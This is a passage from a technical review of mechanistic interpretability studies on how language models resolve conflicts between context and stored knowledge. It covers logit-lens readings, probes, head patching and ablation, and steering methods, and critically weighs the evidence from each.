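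Liu then applied the lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. At layers 9 to 11, "dog" ranked above "cat" on nearly 100% of items, even after eight "cat" labels. By layer 14, that share had fallen to 0%. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overrides it.

The lens result alone doesn't establish this. With balanced labels, accuracy also started near 100% in those middle layers and fell to 49%, so the late layers undo much of the early reading even when nothing is misleading. The correct answer was "dog" for every scored item, so the lens would also give 100% if the middle layers favored "dog" whatever the description. Plotting the same curve for descriptions of cats would distinguish the two explanations.

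Patching gives better evidence about the override. In Pythia-1B, which also has 16 layers, Liu took attention outputs from a run with correct labels and inserted them into the misleading run at layers 7, 10 and 11. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the run with correct labels. The average set of three layers recovered only 18% of the gap between the two runs, so the choice of layers matters. In Llama-3.2-1B the effect is spread across more layers. No single layer recovered more than 7% of the gap, while the best three recovered 42% and the best five (7, 9, 10, 14 and 15) recovered 89%.

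Inserting the outputs of four of Pythia's 128 heads, in layers 7, 8 and 10, recovered 88% of the gap. But when Liu ablated the heads that pushed hardest for "cat" according to direct logit attribution, the model still almost never answered "dog", and it also did worse with balanced labels. One of the ablated heads was also the best single head to patch.

The two results are consistent because the interventions do different things. Ablation only removes a head's push towards "cat", and other heads can make up for the loss. Patching removes that push and also inserts output from a run whose labels support "dog". Ablating a component may therefore have no effect even if patching it can restore an answer.

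The late layers seem to enforce the list of labels in the examples. Liu replaced "cat" with a mixture of five nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex". Across four models, the five together received 42 to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. A single correct example placed just before the question brought accuracy back from 0% to 100%, but the same example had no effect when placed first.

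### One bad example among several

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) uses two tasks that the model can't answer without examples, whereas it often could in Liu's task. In one, the model has to work out which operation an unknown arithmetic operator in the examples stands for. In the other, invented words stand for real ones. In both tasks, one example follows a different rule from the rest, so the conflict is entirely within the prompt.

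That single bad example lowered the accuracy of four Qwen and Llama models by 16 percentage points on average and 58 at worst. In the operator task, when the bad example turned a correct answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B used the bad example's operator 81% of the time.

Probes detected both rules in early and middle layers. For the lens, Jiao and colleagues changed the prompt so that the model had to name the operator instead of calculating with it. The lens showed no noticeable probability for either rule until late in the network, when both rose together. At the top of the network, the correct rule had a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22, whereas the correct rule reached 0.53 without a bad example.

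Unlike in Liu's pattern, the average lens reading here never shows the correct rule leading and then losing, and only a probe detects the rule midway. Averages can hide individual failures. Still, the common summary that the answer is "readable in the middle and lost later" covers both a lens whose ranking reverses and a lens that shows nothing until the end.

Jiao and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to one example and change their output a lot when that example is wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, lower their support for the correct operator once the bad example appears. Ablating five to ten heads of either kind usually helped a little:

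| Model | Vulnerability heads ablated | Susceptible heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.6 to +8.5% | +8.2 to +10.3% | −0.9 to −4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9 to +1.9% | +1.6 to +1.9% | −0.4 to −4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 to +11.1% | +0.9 to +4.3% | −0.7 to −4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.0 to +4.6% | +1.3 to +2.0% | −0.9 to −4.9% |

These are relative improvements, so 10% would raise an accuracy of 50% to 55%. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating five vulnerability heads had no effect, and ablating eight gave the best result in the table. The heads contribute to the errors, since ablating random heads made performance worse. But in the two larger models, most of the damage must come from somewhere else. Jiao and colleagues confirmed the heads' role only by ablation, not by the kind of patching Liu used.

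*CoRect* (2026) describes a similar loss in question answering. It counts 154 cases in which the correct answer ranks high in the middle layers and fades later, and another 128 in which it stays dominant until the last step. The paper calls this "parametric suppression" and proposes changing the decoding process to recover such answers. Judging these counts requires knowing how often a *wrong* answer rises and fades in the same way. If wrong answers often do this, recovering the answer that led in the middle layers would introduce errors as well as remove them.

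### What the lens can miss

Early layers needn't store concepts along the output layer's directions, so a tie or lead that the lens shows there can be an artefact. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that even a correct reading has limits, because later layers may overwrite the leading token or rely on information that never appears among the top tokens. Liu argues that miscalibration cancels out when the same lens is used for both the misleading and the balanced condition, but this is true only of the difference between the two curves, not of the near-100% accuracy they share.

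The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to correct for this mismatch. It learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts them until the reading at each layer matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes early readings more sensible, but the correction also learns to predict the final answer. It may therefore put London ahead at layer 6 because of a cue that usually precedes "London", before any layer has copied the word. The results above all come from the plain lens, as do those of Fouilhé and colleagues for 31 text models.

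Lens studies usually score only the first token of the answer, which can misidentify the source the model followed. By this measure InternVL2-8B follows the image on 58% of the colour pictures, yet its accuracy before steering was 83.6%. The gap is too large to be explained by the steering test's use of only 293 of the 493 pictures. More likely, that test scored the whole reply, while first-token scoring misses replies such as "The banana is blue", which start with neither colour. The same effect may explain why InternVL2-26B did so badly with "Can you tell me …", which invites an answer beginning with "Yes" or "The". The number of spellings counted also affects the result. BLIP-2's image answer had an average rank of 170 in the vocabulary with one spelling and about 3 with six.

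Sometimes the first token of an answer carries no information about the conflict. In another of Liu's experiments, the labels were "very positive" and "very negative". All three models began every answer with "very", and the misleading examples took effect at the second token, so a lens applied at the usual answer position would not have shown the conflict.

The lens also doesn't show what happens at other positions. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave vision-language models a text that contradicted a known fact about a person, building or artwork, and either named the subject or showed a picture of it. Most of the models kept their stored answers more often with a picture than with a name. Ablating feed-forward blocks in early to middle layers at the subject's token positions moved those answers towards the text. A lens at the answer position can register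 the result of that processing once it arrives there, but can't show where the processing took place.

### Probes for the conflict and for the source

Probes can detect signals that the lens can't, including ones that favour neither answer. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of probe on the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, using passages in which Longpre and colleagues had swapped one name for another. The first kind classified whether a passage contradicted or supported the model's stored answer. At the answer position, its accuracy was at chance in the first layers, began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layers 13 and 14.

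The second kind used only contradictory passages and predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from stored knowledge. Its predictions kept improving until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model detects the conflict before it selects which source to use.

Two peaks a couple of layers apart are weak evidence for that order. The probes had different labels and training examples, both curves rose gradually, and the second task may be harder. The evidence for the depth is stronger, because Minder and colleagues reversed the preferred source by patching layers 12 to 16 of a closely related model. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mei and colleagues, 2024) also found that middle layers indicate which source a model is using.

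Between layers 20 and 30, a few large entries also dominate the activation vector more when the model follows the passage than when it uses stored knowledge. Zhao and colleagues suggest using such differences to predict which source the model will use before it answers. But the lens may already show the leading answer by those layers, so these differences could be a consequence of the model's choice.

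A more basic problem is that a probe might predict its labels from unintended cues. The first probe compares contradictory prompts with supportive ones, and swapping a name often makes a passage incoherent, as Xie and colleagues objected. The probe could therefore score well by detecting incoherence rather than a conflict with the model's stored knowledge. The second probe avoids this problem because all its passages are contradictory. It might still rely on the subject of the question, since models store some facts more strongly than others. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' baseline for instruction conflicts, which used only a description of the prompt, shows how well such cues can predict results.

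### Probes on code

Programming conflicts show how easily a probe can learn the type of prompt. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models solve a Python exercise, then told them that a function they had used no longer existed and asked again. A probe on the 1-billion-parameter model reached 98% accuracy at layer 3 and 100% at layer 6. On questions about capitals and Olympic winners, accuracy rose more slowly, reaching between 97.6% and 99.4% at the last layer of the three models.

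Bae and colleagues' data suggest that these probes do not detect which source the response relies on, although the paper describes them that way. The code set has 234 "conflict" statements and 234 "true" ones, but the 8-billion-parameter model avoided a supposedly removed function only 17% of the time, so the even split can't reflect how it usually behaved. The labels seem to reflect what the prompt said, and a few layers are enough to detect a sentence about a removed function. In the question-answering set, 67% of the statements are conflicts, and the probe scores about 67% at the first layer, so at that layer it does no better than always answering "conflict".

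Probes tested on a different domain from the one they were trained on have a harder time succeeding just by recognising the prompt. Bae and colleagues trained probes on the questions and applied them to code. Accuracy was close to 50% in most layers, and often exactly 50%, as happens when a classifier gives every example the same label. Accuracy was higher at layers 18 to 21 of the 8-billion-parameter model, with a peak of 80.65% at layer 20.

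Bae and colleagues see this as an early sign of a general representation of conflict in larger models, but the evidence is thin. A more flexible, nonlinear probe scored 50% at the same layer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to 28% at layer 23, so the direction learned from questions pointed the wrong way on code. With dozens of layers in three models to choose from, one high peak might not recur on another dataset.

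Accurate probes were also poor guides for steering. Bae and colleagues steered models both ways along each probe's direction, at the layer where the probe was most accurate. The two ways combined changed the source the model used in at most 23% of attempts for any model and dataset.

### Probes on retrieved text, reasoning and tracked entities

Knowledge editing datasets pair real facts with altered versions. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains probes on such pairs to flag sentences in retrieved documents that conflict with stored knowledge. The probes reached 97 to 98% accuracy on held-out facts of the same kind and 80 to 89% on three retrieval benchmarks. They transferred better than those of Bae and colleagues, although the training and benchmark data both consist of factual statements in plain English.

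The probe reads each sentence on its own, before the model has to answer anything, so it can't be detecting a choice between sources and may be closer to a detector of false statements. It can still be useful, because the system marks the sentences it flags and trains the model to attend to them. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 74.4 with a working probe and 60.3 with a random one.

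The paper also reports that conflicting and agreeing statements grow further apart with depth, but its figures for Qwen models are uneven. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the divergence between the two groups is 0.55 at layer 4, 0.23 at layer 8 and 0.66 at layer 32. The last layers separate the groups most, but the figures don't show a clear layer at which the conflict appears.

A model that reasons at length can meet a conflict at any step. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates *objective conflict*, a contradiction in the input or between the input and stored knowledge, from *effective conflict*, in which the model relies on incompatible facts at a particular step. A language model marked the spans of reasoning that showed effective conflict, and found them in 78 to 90% of the samples. The paper then tests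 whether probes can identify these spans token by token and classify each conflict as between image and text, image and stored knowledge, or text and stored knowledge.

In two 7-billion-parameter models, linear probes worked best at layers 15 to 22. In an 11-billion-parameter Llama, they were still at their best at layer 39, the last of its 40 layers if the count starts at 0. Tang and colleagues' summary, "mid-to-late", therefore covers quite different depths. At each model's chosen layer, the probes reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99 when scored by the strongest signal in each span. When scored on individual tokens, they missed 47% of the tokens marked as conflicts.

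The distinction between the two kinds of conflict is useful because a contradiction in the input needn't affect every step. But each input contained only one type of clash, so a probe could identify the type by recognising the kind of input. The span labels come from the model's own text, so a probe may also respond to wording, such as expressions of doubt. The results therefore show at which layers these reasoning states are easy to classify, but not where the model picks a source.

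Most probes have fixed categories and can't test for a particular name. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, from 2025, introduces an "entity-aware" probe that can. Special tokens mark the entity to look for, and a small trainable addition to the model's weights processes them. The same probe can follow both London and Paris through the layers of one run. According to the paper, context and stored knowledge move between tokens through different sets of attention heads. Conflicting information persists across the layers, while information that several sources agree on accumulates and has more influence on the answer.

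If that is right, the losing answer needn't disappear at any particular layer, and it would be a mistake to look for the point where it does. However, the added weights make the result harder to interpret, because they make it easier for the probe to combine clues that the original model keeps apart. Finding London at a layer therefore doesn't prove that the next layer can use it. The claim about separate sets of heads is easier to test, since an experimenter can switch those heads off and see which answer becomes less likely.

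## Attention heads that favour context or stored knowledge

Only attention heads can bring "London" from its own token position to the answer position, so they are an obvious place to look for the mechanism that selects London or Paris. Since 2023, several groups have ranked heads by how much each favours one answer over the other, then switched off or amplified the top-ranked heads. In small models this can reverse many answers. It works less reliably in larger models and with other prompts, partly because a head's role depends on the prompt and partly because changing these heads also changes what the rest of the network computes.

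### Scoring a head

An attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so direct logit attribution works for single heads as well as for layers. If $a_{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $\ell$ adds at the answer position, its direct contribution to the margin (context answer minus stored answer) is

$$d_{\ell,h} = (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Paris}})\cdot a_{\ell,h},$$

again leaving out normalisation. A positive value means that the head pushes towards London. A negative value can mean that it raises Paris or that it lowers London, so it helps to compute the two logits separately.

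This score ignores everything a head does through later layers, so it would miss a head that only writes "use the context". The score also doesn't show whether the head is responding to the false claim. *Path patching* does, by comparing two prompts. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used it to score heads for the context answer in three steps:

1. Run the original prompt and save the output of every head.
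2. Run a corrupted prompt, in which a placeholder replaces the false capital, and save the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt once more with every head fixed at its original output, except for one, which gets its output from the corrupted run.

The head's score is the resulting change in the gap between the two answers. All the other heads are fixed, so the swap can't change their outputs, but it can still change the outputs of the feed-forward blocks.

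Suppose layer 7 of the eight-layer network has three heads. The first copies London and adds +3.0 to the margin. The second lowers the logit of whatever capital the context names and adds −1.5. The third slightly favours London in every prompt and adds +0.5. The total is +2.0, as before. With the placeholder in the prompt, the first two heads add nothing, so path patching gives them scores of +3.0 and −1.5. The third head has the same output in both runs, so it scores zero even though it directly adds +0.5.

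### Memory heads and context heads

In 2023, Yu and colleagues proposed that some attention heads promote the stored answer and others promote the answer given in the context. Jin and colleagues called these *memory heads* and *context heads*, and traced how they get their information in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1,200 heads. They blocked attention from the answer position to one part of the prompt at a time, in windows of nine layers. The answer position first received information about the question, then drew on the sentence with the false claim in middle to late layers.

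When the model gave the stored answer, blocking its attention to the false capital in the prompt made that answer more likely, but blocking its attention to the country's name in the same sentence made it less likely. The model apparently used the country's name in the false sentence to retrieve the true capital. When Jin and colleagues added a second sentence that gave the true capital, GPT-2 XL chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, mostly by copying it from that sentence instead of recalling it, so an answer that matches stored knowledge doesn't always come from the weights.

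To control which source a model uses, Jin and colleagues set the outputs of heads favouring the other source to zero. They used development data to choose what share of heads to remove. On prompts about capitals, averaged over eight models, removing context heads raised the share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing stored-knowledge heads raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. In GPT-2 XL, the share of stored answers reached 97.9% when the heads to remove were chosen by path patching, compared with 72.4% when they were chosen by a gradient-based score, which mixes in the influence of other heads.

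The same heads worked less evenly on other relations. On questions about continents, they raised the share of stored answers from 30.9% to 90.5% in LLaMA2-7B but only from 41.5% to 53.1% in GPT-2 XL. Jin and colleagues also warn that these heads may have other functions, and did not test how removing them affects the model's other abilities. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes "entrainment heads" that process contextual information even when nothing in the prompt contradicts stored knowledge, so some heads that handle the prompt may have little to do with conflict.

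### Winning by suppression

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) ran the original iPhone experiment in *Competition of Mechanisms*. Their prompts put "Redefine:" before a false claim, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and GPT-2 small favoured the false completion over the true one on 96% of them. The first five layers contributed almost nothing to the margin between the two completions. In later layers, attention blocks contributed more than feed-forward blocks, and a few heads accounted for much of the attention contribution. Heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 (counting from 0) supplied 65% of that layer's push towards the false completion. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 pushed towards the true completion, and together supplied about 70% of the network's negative contributions to the margin.

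These two heads look like memory heads because they suppress "Google", not because they recall "Apple". They attend mainly to "Google" and lower its logit by 1.13 and 1.05, while giving "Apple" less support than the average for their layers. The stored answer's logit can therefore rise relative to its rival's without any head promoting it. Ortu and colleagues suggest that lowering one logit may be easier for a head to learn than raising the right one. But in Jin and colleagues' tests, the outputs of memory heads often pointed to the stored answer itself, so the two papers may be describing different kinds of head.

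The two suppressing heads act on the information at "Google", so increasing their attention to it should favour "Apple". Ortu and colleagues multiplied that attention weight by 5 in both heads of GPT-2 small, which raised stored answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised them from 30% to 50%. Removing the two heads from GPT-2 small lowered stored answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

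### The reproduction

Dotsinski and colleagues repeated these experiments on cleaner data. They kept only prompts where the model knew the true answer and chose one of the two answers after the false sentence was added. They also reworded the second half of the prompt as a question: "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table gives their counts for GPT-2 small, with and without the fivefold attention weights. The "neither" column is calculated from the number of prompts in each set.

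| Prompt | Suppressing heads | Stored answer | Context answer | Neither | Stored share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | unchanged | 304 | 5,794 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Repeated sentence | amplified | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 | 46.1% |
| Question | unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 | 49.8% |
| Question | amplified | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 | 94.0% |

Asking a question therefore increased the model's use of the stored answer about as much as changing the two heads did. The comparison is approximate because the two sets contain different prompts, but the gap between 5% and 50% is too large to ignore. Much of GPT-2 small's preference for the context in the original experiment seems to come from its tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way.

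The 94% in the last row is misleading because it leaves out the 1,403 prompts on which the model gave neither answer. Amplifying the heads raised stored answers from 50% to 64% of all question prompts. It removed 1,996 context answers but added only 593 stored ones, as we would expect if the heads suppress the copied word without supplying the true one.

The effect also depended on the first word of the prompt. Amplifying the heads raised the share of stored-knowledge answers from below 7% to 31% when the prompt began with "Review" and to 50% when it began with "Validate".

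Subject matter made a bigger difference. More than half of the original prompts concern cars or computers, and most of those are about who makes a product whose name begins with the maker's, such as "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". After the change, stored answers outnumbered context answers in these two categories and in telecommunications, while context answers remained more common in all the others. When a product's name includes the maker's, the "stored" answer is also in the prompt, so some of the apparent recall may be copying. The heads that contributed most to the margin were also slightly different on prompts from other subject areas.

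In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that contributed strongly to the context answer, head 20 in layer 27. Switching it off, or multiplying by 5 the attention of the two heads that most favoured the stored answer, raised the share of stored answers only from 15% to 22%. They suggest that the relevant heads may be less specialised in this model, or that the logit lens may fail to find them.

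Minder and colleagues reversed the choice of source at layers 12 to 16 in a fine-tuned version of this model, which supports the second explanation, at least in part. Dotsinski and colleagues saw almost no effect on either answer's logit in the first 15 layers, and little contribution from any block until about layer 23. A method that ranks heads by how much they add to the two logits will pick late heads that write the answer, even if earlier heads have already selected the source.

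### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their role when the conflict changes. They asked Gemma-2B questions about capitals with no false claim, with one false sentence, and with a paragraph elaborating the false claim. They then set the output of one component at a time to zero. Removing almost any layer's attention or feed-forward block made the stored answer less likely when there was no false claim, but more likely when there was a false paragraph.

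Part of this contrast was bound to appear. Li and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly when given no false claim, so the stored answer started out likely and most disturbances could only lower its probability. With the paragraph, the stored answer's probability was 0.03, so it could fall little further.

The results for single heads are more informative. The table covers the four heads whose removal most helped the context answer in prompts with one false sentence. It shows how ablating them changed the probability of each answer.

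| Ablated head | One sentence: context answer | One sentence: stored answer | Paragraph: context answer | Paragraph: stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

When the context was one sentence, removing any of the four heads helped the context answer, so all four favoured the stored answer. The paper calls them "context heads", which reverses the usual meaning. When the context was a paragraph, the last two heads favoured the context answer. Removing the other two still raised the context answer's probability in the same prompts, so a limit on how far probabilities can move doesn't easily explain this change.

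Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry contextual information and parametric memory at once, which they call superposition. The table directly shows that a head's net effect depends on the prompt. A head might always write something about both cities, or it might write about different cities in different prompts. Either behaviour would be a problem for fixed labels. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

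Li and colleagues found attention heads whose individual removal made the stored answer more likely in prompts with a false paragraph, but removing more of these heads together did not always increase the effect. Removing the best one raised the stored answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14.

They explain how this can happen with a toy transformer that has two layers of one head each. It learns to recall facts about a subject and to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a cue. The first head marks which token followed the cue, and the second head handles both tasks. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the second head's attention scores for the token to copy and for the subject, and let $C_3$ and $C_4$ be the strengths with which it writes the copied and the stored answer. When a prompt contains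 both, the stored answer wins if

$$e^{C_2}C_4 > e^{C_1}C_3.$$

The exponentials come from the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. If copying dominates in the intact model, both heads look like context heads. But when the first head is removed, the second can't locate the token to copy and outputs the stored fact instead. Removing both heads therefore removes the stored answer too.

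### Just Run Twice

The method that Li and colleagues built on this idea, *Just Run Twice*, changes a few heads without retraining the model. To favour stored knowledge, it works as follows:

1. Take four example questions, each in the three forms described above.
2. Strengthen and weaken each head in turn by several factors, and record how the probability of the stored answer changes.
3. Discard any head that makes the stored answer less likely in any of the three forms. From the rest, keep the best five in small models or the best ten in larger ones, with separate lists for heads to strengthen and heads to weaken.
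4. Run a new prompt without any changes and save the outputs of the selected heads.
5. Run the same prompt again, adding a multiple of each saved output to that head's current output.

If $a^{(1)}$ is a head's output in the unmodified run and $a^{(2)}$ its output in the second run, the last step is

$$a^{(2)} \leftarrow a^{(2)} + \beta\,a^{(1)}.$$

Validation data determine $\beta$, which is between 0 and 5 for heads to strengthen and between −3 and 0 for heads to weaken. The control, *Just Run Once*, uses the same heads but adds $\beta\,a^{(2)}$. With $\beta = -1$, the control deletes the head's output. At the same value, running twice subtracts only what the head wrote in the intact model and keeps any new output caused by changes to other heads. In the toy transformer, this preserves the newly recalled fact.

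The next table gives the percentage of true answers when the prompt contains a false paragraph, averaged over capitals and five other relations. "Pruning" is Jin and colleagues' method, with 200 examples used to choose the heads. For all three methods, the heads were chosen using only prompts about capitals.

| Model | Unchanged | Pruning | Run once | Run twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.2 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
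| Llama-2-7B | 0.2 | 54.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.4 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 84.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.8 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 66.5 |
| Phi-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 50.2 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 0.0 | 43.2 | 51.6 | 63.5 |

The second run raised accuracy by 3 to 21 percentage points over a single run with the same heads. Average accuracy on prompts without a false claim hardly fell in any model, and rose in Llama-3-8B and StableLM. Rewording the conflicting prompts lowered accuracy by 3 to 14 points in the three models tested, but it stayed far above that of the unchanged models.

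Steering towards the context was less successful. Li and colleagues tested Just Run Twice on Longpre and colleagues' passages with swapped names, and compared it with contrastive decoding, which exaggerates the context's effect on the output without changing any heads. Just Run Twice raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 18.5% to 35.3%, while contrastive decoding raised it to 34.7%. In OLMo, Phi-2 and StableLM, contrastive decoding was clearly better. In most models, the biggest gains from Just Run Twice were on proverbs that the model had to finish with an unexpected word, the task Li and colleagues had used to choose the heads.

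These results show that a handful of heads can force a model to use one source, but not that the model normally chooses its source with those heads. The multipliers can be large, and no baseline applied them to randomly chosen heads.

### Entropy neurons in the final layer

Feed-forward blocks may also hold back copying, even in the last layer. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied *entropy neurons*, which write mostly along directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. These neurons can still affect the output through normalisation. When they make the residual stream vector larger, the model divides the whole vector by a larger number, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident.

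Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable token, and rescaling can't change which token that is. An entropy neuron could therefore change the answer only through the small part of its output that reaches the logits, so one would expect few answers to change.

Replacing the activations of entropy neurons (12 of them in Phi-1.5) with their average values changed the source of the answer on 0.1 to 1.0% of prompts in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers did the same to 100 random sets of neurons from the same layer. The entropy neurons had a greater effect than 99% of the random sets in Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, but only 91% in Mistral-7B.

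Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. In four of the models, most of the evidence comes from prompts on which the model had given neither the stored nor the context answer. Llama-3-8B switched to the context answer on 6.2% of those prompts, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Switches from the stored answer to the context answer were more common than with random neurons only in Phi-1.5 (0.4% against 0.2%) and Mistral-7B (2.2% against 0.6%). They were rarer than with random neurons in Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B.

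The result also depends heavily on the replacement value. In Llama-3-8B, using the average changed the source on 0.5% of prompts, while using a value three standard deviations above it changed the source on 99.5%. A value that extreme probably disrupts the model's output generally. The neurons may slightly reduce copying, but there is little evidence that they determine whether the model gives the stored or the contextual answer.

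### How the network compensates for a missing head

Ablation can also make a component seem less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's effect in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask it to recall a fact. A layer's *direct effect* is what it adds to the logit of the leading answer. Its *total effect* is the change in that logit when an experimenter ablates the layer, by replacing its output with one from another prompt, and lets the later layers respond. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers after it.

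When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

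$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Removing a helpful head sometimes made the model do better.

Self-repair can occur without a spare head that activates only when another fails. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Normalisation also contributes. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat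 the figure as a rough guide. They also advise against setting outputs to zero, because this changes the vector's length more than substituting an average or an output from another prompt.

Neither paper studied conflicts, and both followed the logit of one token. Normalisation matters less for the choice between London and Paris because it can't change which one leads, but the other reactions can. In the original run of the eight-layer network, removing layer 7's contribution of +2.0 should leave a final margin of −1.0, so Paris wins. But if layer 8 then adds +3.0 instead of +1.5, the margin ends at +0.5 and London still wins. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would conclude that layer 7 is irrelevant, even though it was the largest source of support for London.

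A head whose ablation has little effect may therefore still be important in the intact model, so an experimenter has to check what later layers did differently. Rushing and Nanda note that compensation is usually incomplete and that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so ablation will still find many of the important ones.

A successful ablation is also weak evidence for a single switch, because ablating other heads might have worked as well. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examined conflicts between two answers stored in the weights, and patched heads to change which one the model gives. Patching the five best heads in a layer was not enough to steer the output. Patching thirty heads from across the network, about as many as one layer contains, worked much better than patching all the heads in any single layer. For this kind of conflict, at least, the decision is not made entirely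 in one layer.

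## Swapping activations to find where a text model chooses its source

Ranking attention heads by how strongly they push towards London or Paris misses any component that only signals "use the context". Minder and colleagues looked for such a signal by swapping activations between prompts with instructions to use different sources. They found a single direction in one layer that can change which source a model uses. Other groups have since reused the method, but researchers disagree about whether models normally use the directions it finds.

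### A model that can follow either source

The method needs a model that will use either source on request. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples, updating only its attention blocks. Each example had a paragraph supporting a false answer (for example, that Tehran is the capital of Madagascar), a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to consider only the context.

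Minder and colleagues measured *paired accuracy*. An example counts as correct only if the model gives the context answer when told to use the context and the stored answer when told to ignore it, so a model that always follows the same source scores zero. After fine-tuning, the model scored 90–95% on new examples of the same kind. It did much worse on arithmetic in which the context redefines a number, for instance by setting 5 equal to 9 before asking for (5 + 1)/2. The researchers note that their models follow the context best when they can copy the answer directly from it.

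### Three searches through the layers

A model that can do this task has to retrieve the stored answer, extract the context answer and select one of them. Minder and colleagues looked for each step with its own pairs of prompts, which differ only in the instruction, only in the question or only in the false capital. They swapped the outputs of attention blocks at the answer position. A 32-layer model has about four billion possible sets of layers, so they searched step by step:

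1. Swap the attention output of the lowest layer, then of the lowest two, and so on, until the source run's answer reaches a probability of 0.88 at some layer.
2. Drop layers from the bottom of this range for as long as the answer stays that probable.
3. If the answer fades again before the output, add the later layers where its probability changes, until it leads its rival by 0.3 at the end.

They read the probabilities at intermediate layers by feeding each state back into the model and having it output the token that the state best represents. They consider this technique, called a "patchscope", more reliable than the logit lens.

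When the prompts differed only in the instruction, the search returned layers 12 to 16 for both directions of the swap. The context answer became probable only after layer 24, so the swapped outputs seem to have carried the instruction's effect rather than the word "London".

For the stored answer, the search returned layers 13 to 18 and layer 24. When only layers 13 to 18 were swapped, the source run's capital became probable between layers 17 and 23, then faded because layer 24 was still suppressing it. For the context answer, swapping layer 24 and the layers above it was enough, but without layer 24 the new answer never became the most probable. Minder and colleagues suggest that layer 24 reads the choice and loads the corresponding answer.

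The model thus loads the context answer well after it chooses a source, but the layers that bring in the stored answer overlap with those that set the choice. Other sets of layers also work. The first version of the paper listed slightly different layers, which the researchers had picked by hand, and their additional tests found several sets with the same effect.

Feed-forward blocks at the answer position matter less than attention blocks. Swapping all of them raised the probability of the source run's stored answer to at most 54%, compared with 86% for swapping the seven attention blocks. Feed-forward blocks at earlier positions may still supply the fact, which attention then moves to the answer position.

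### One direction at layer 16

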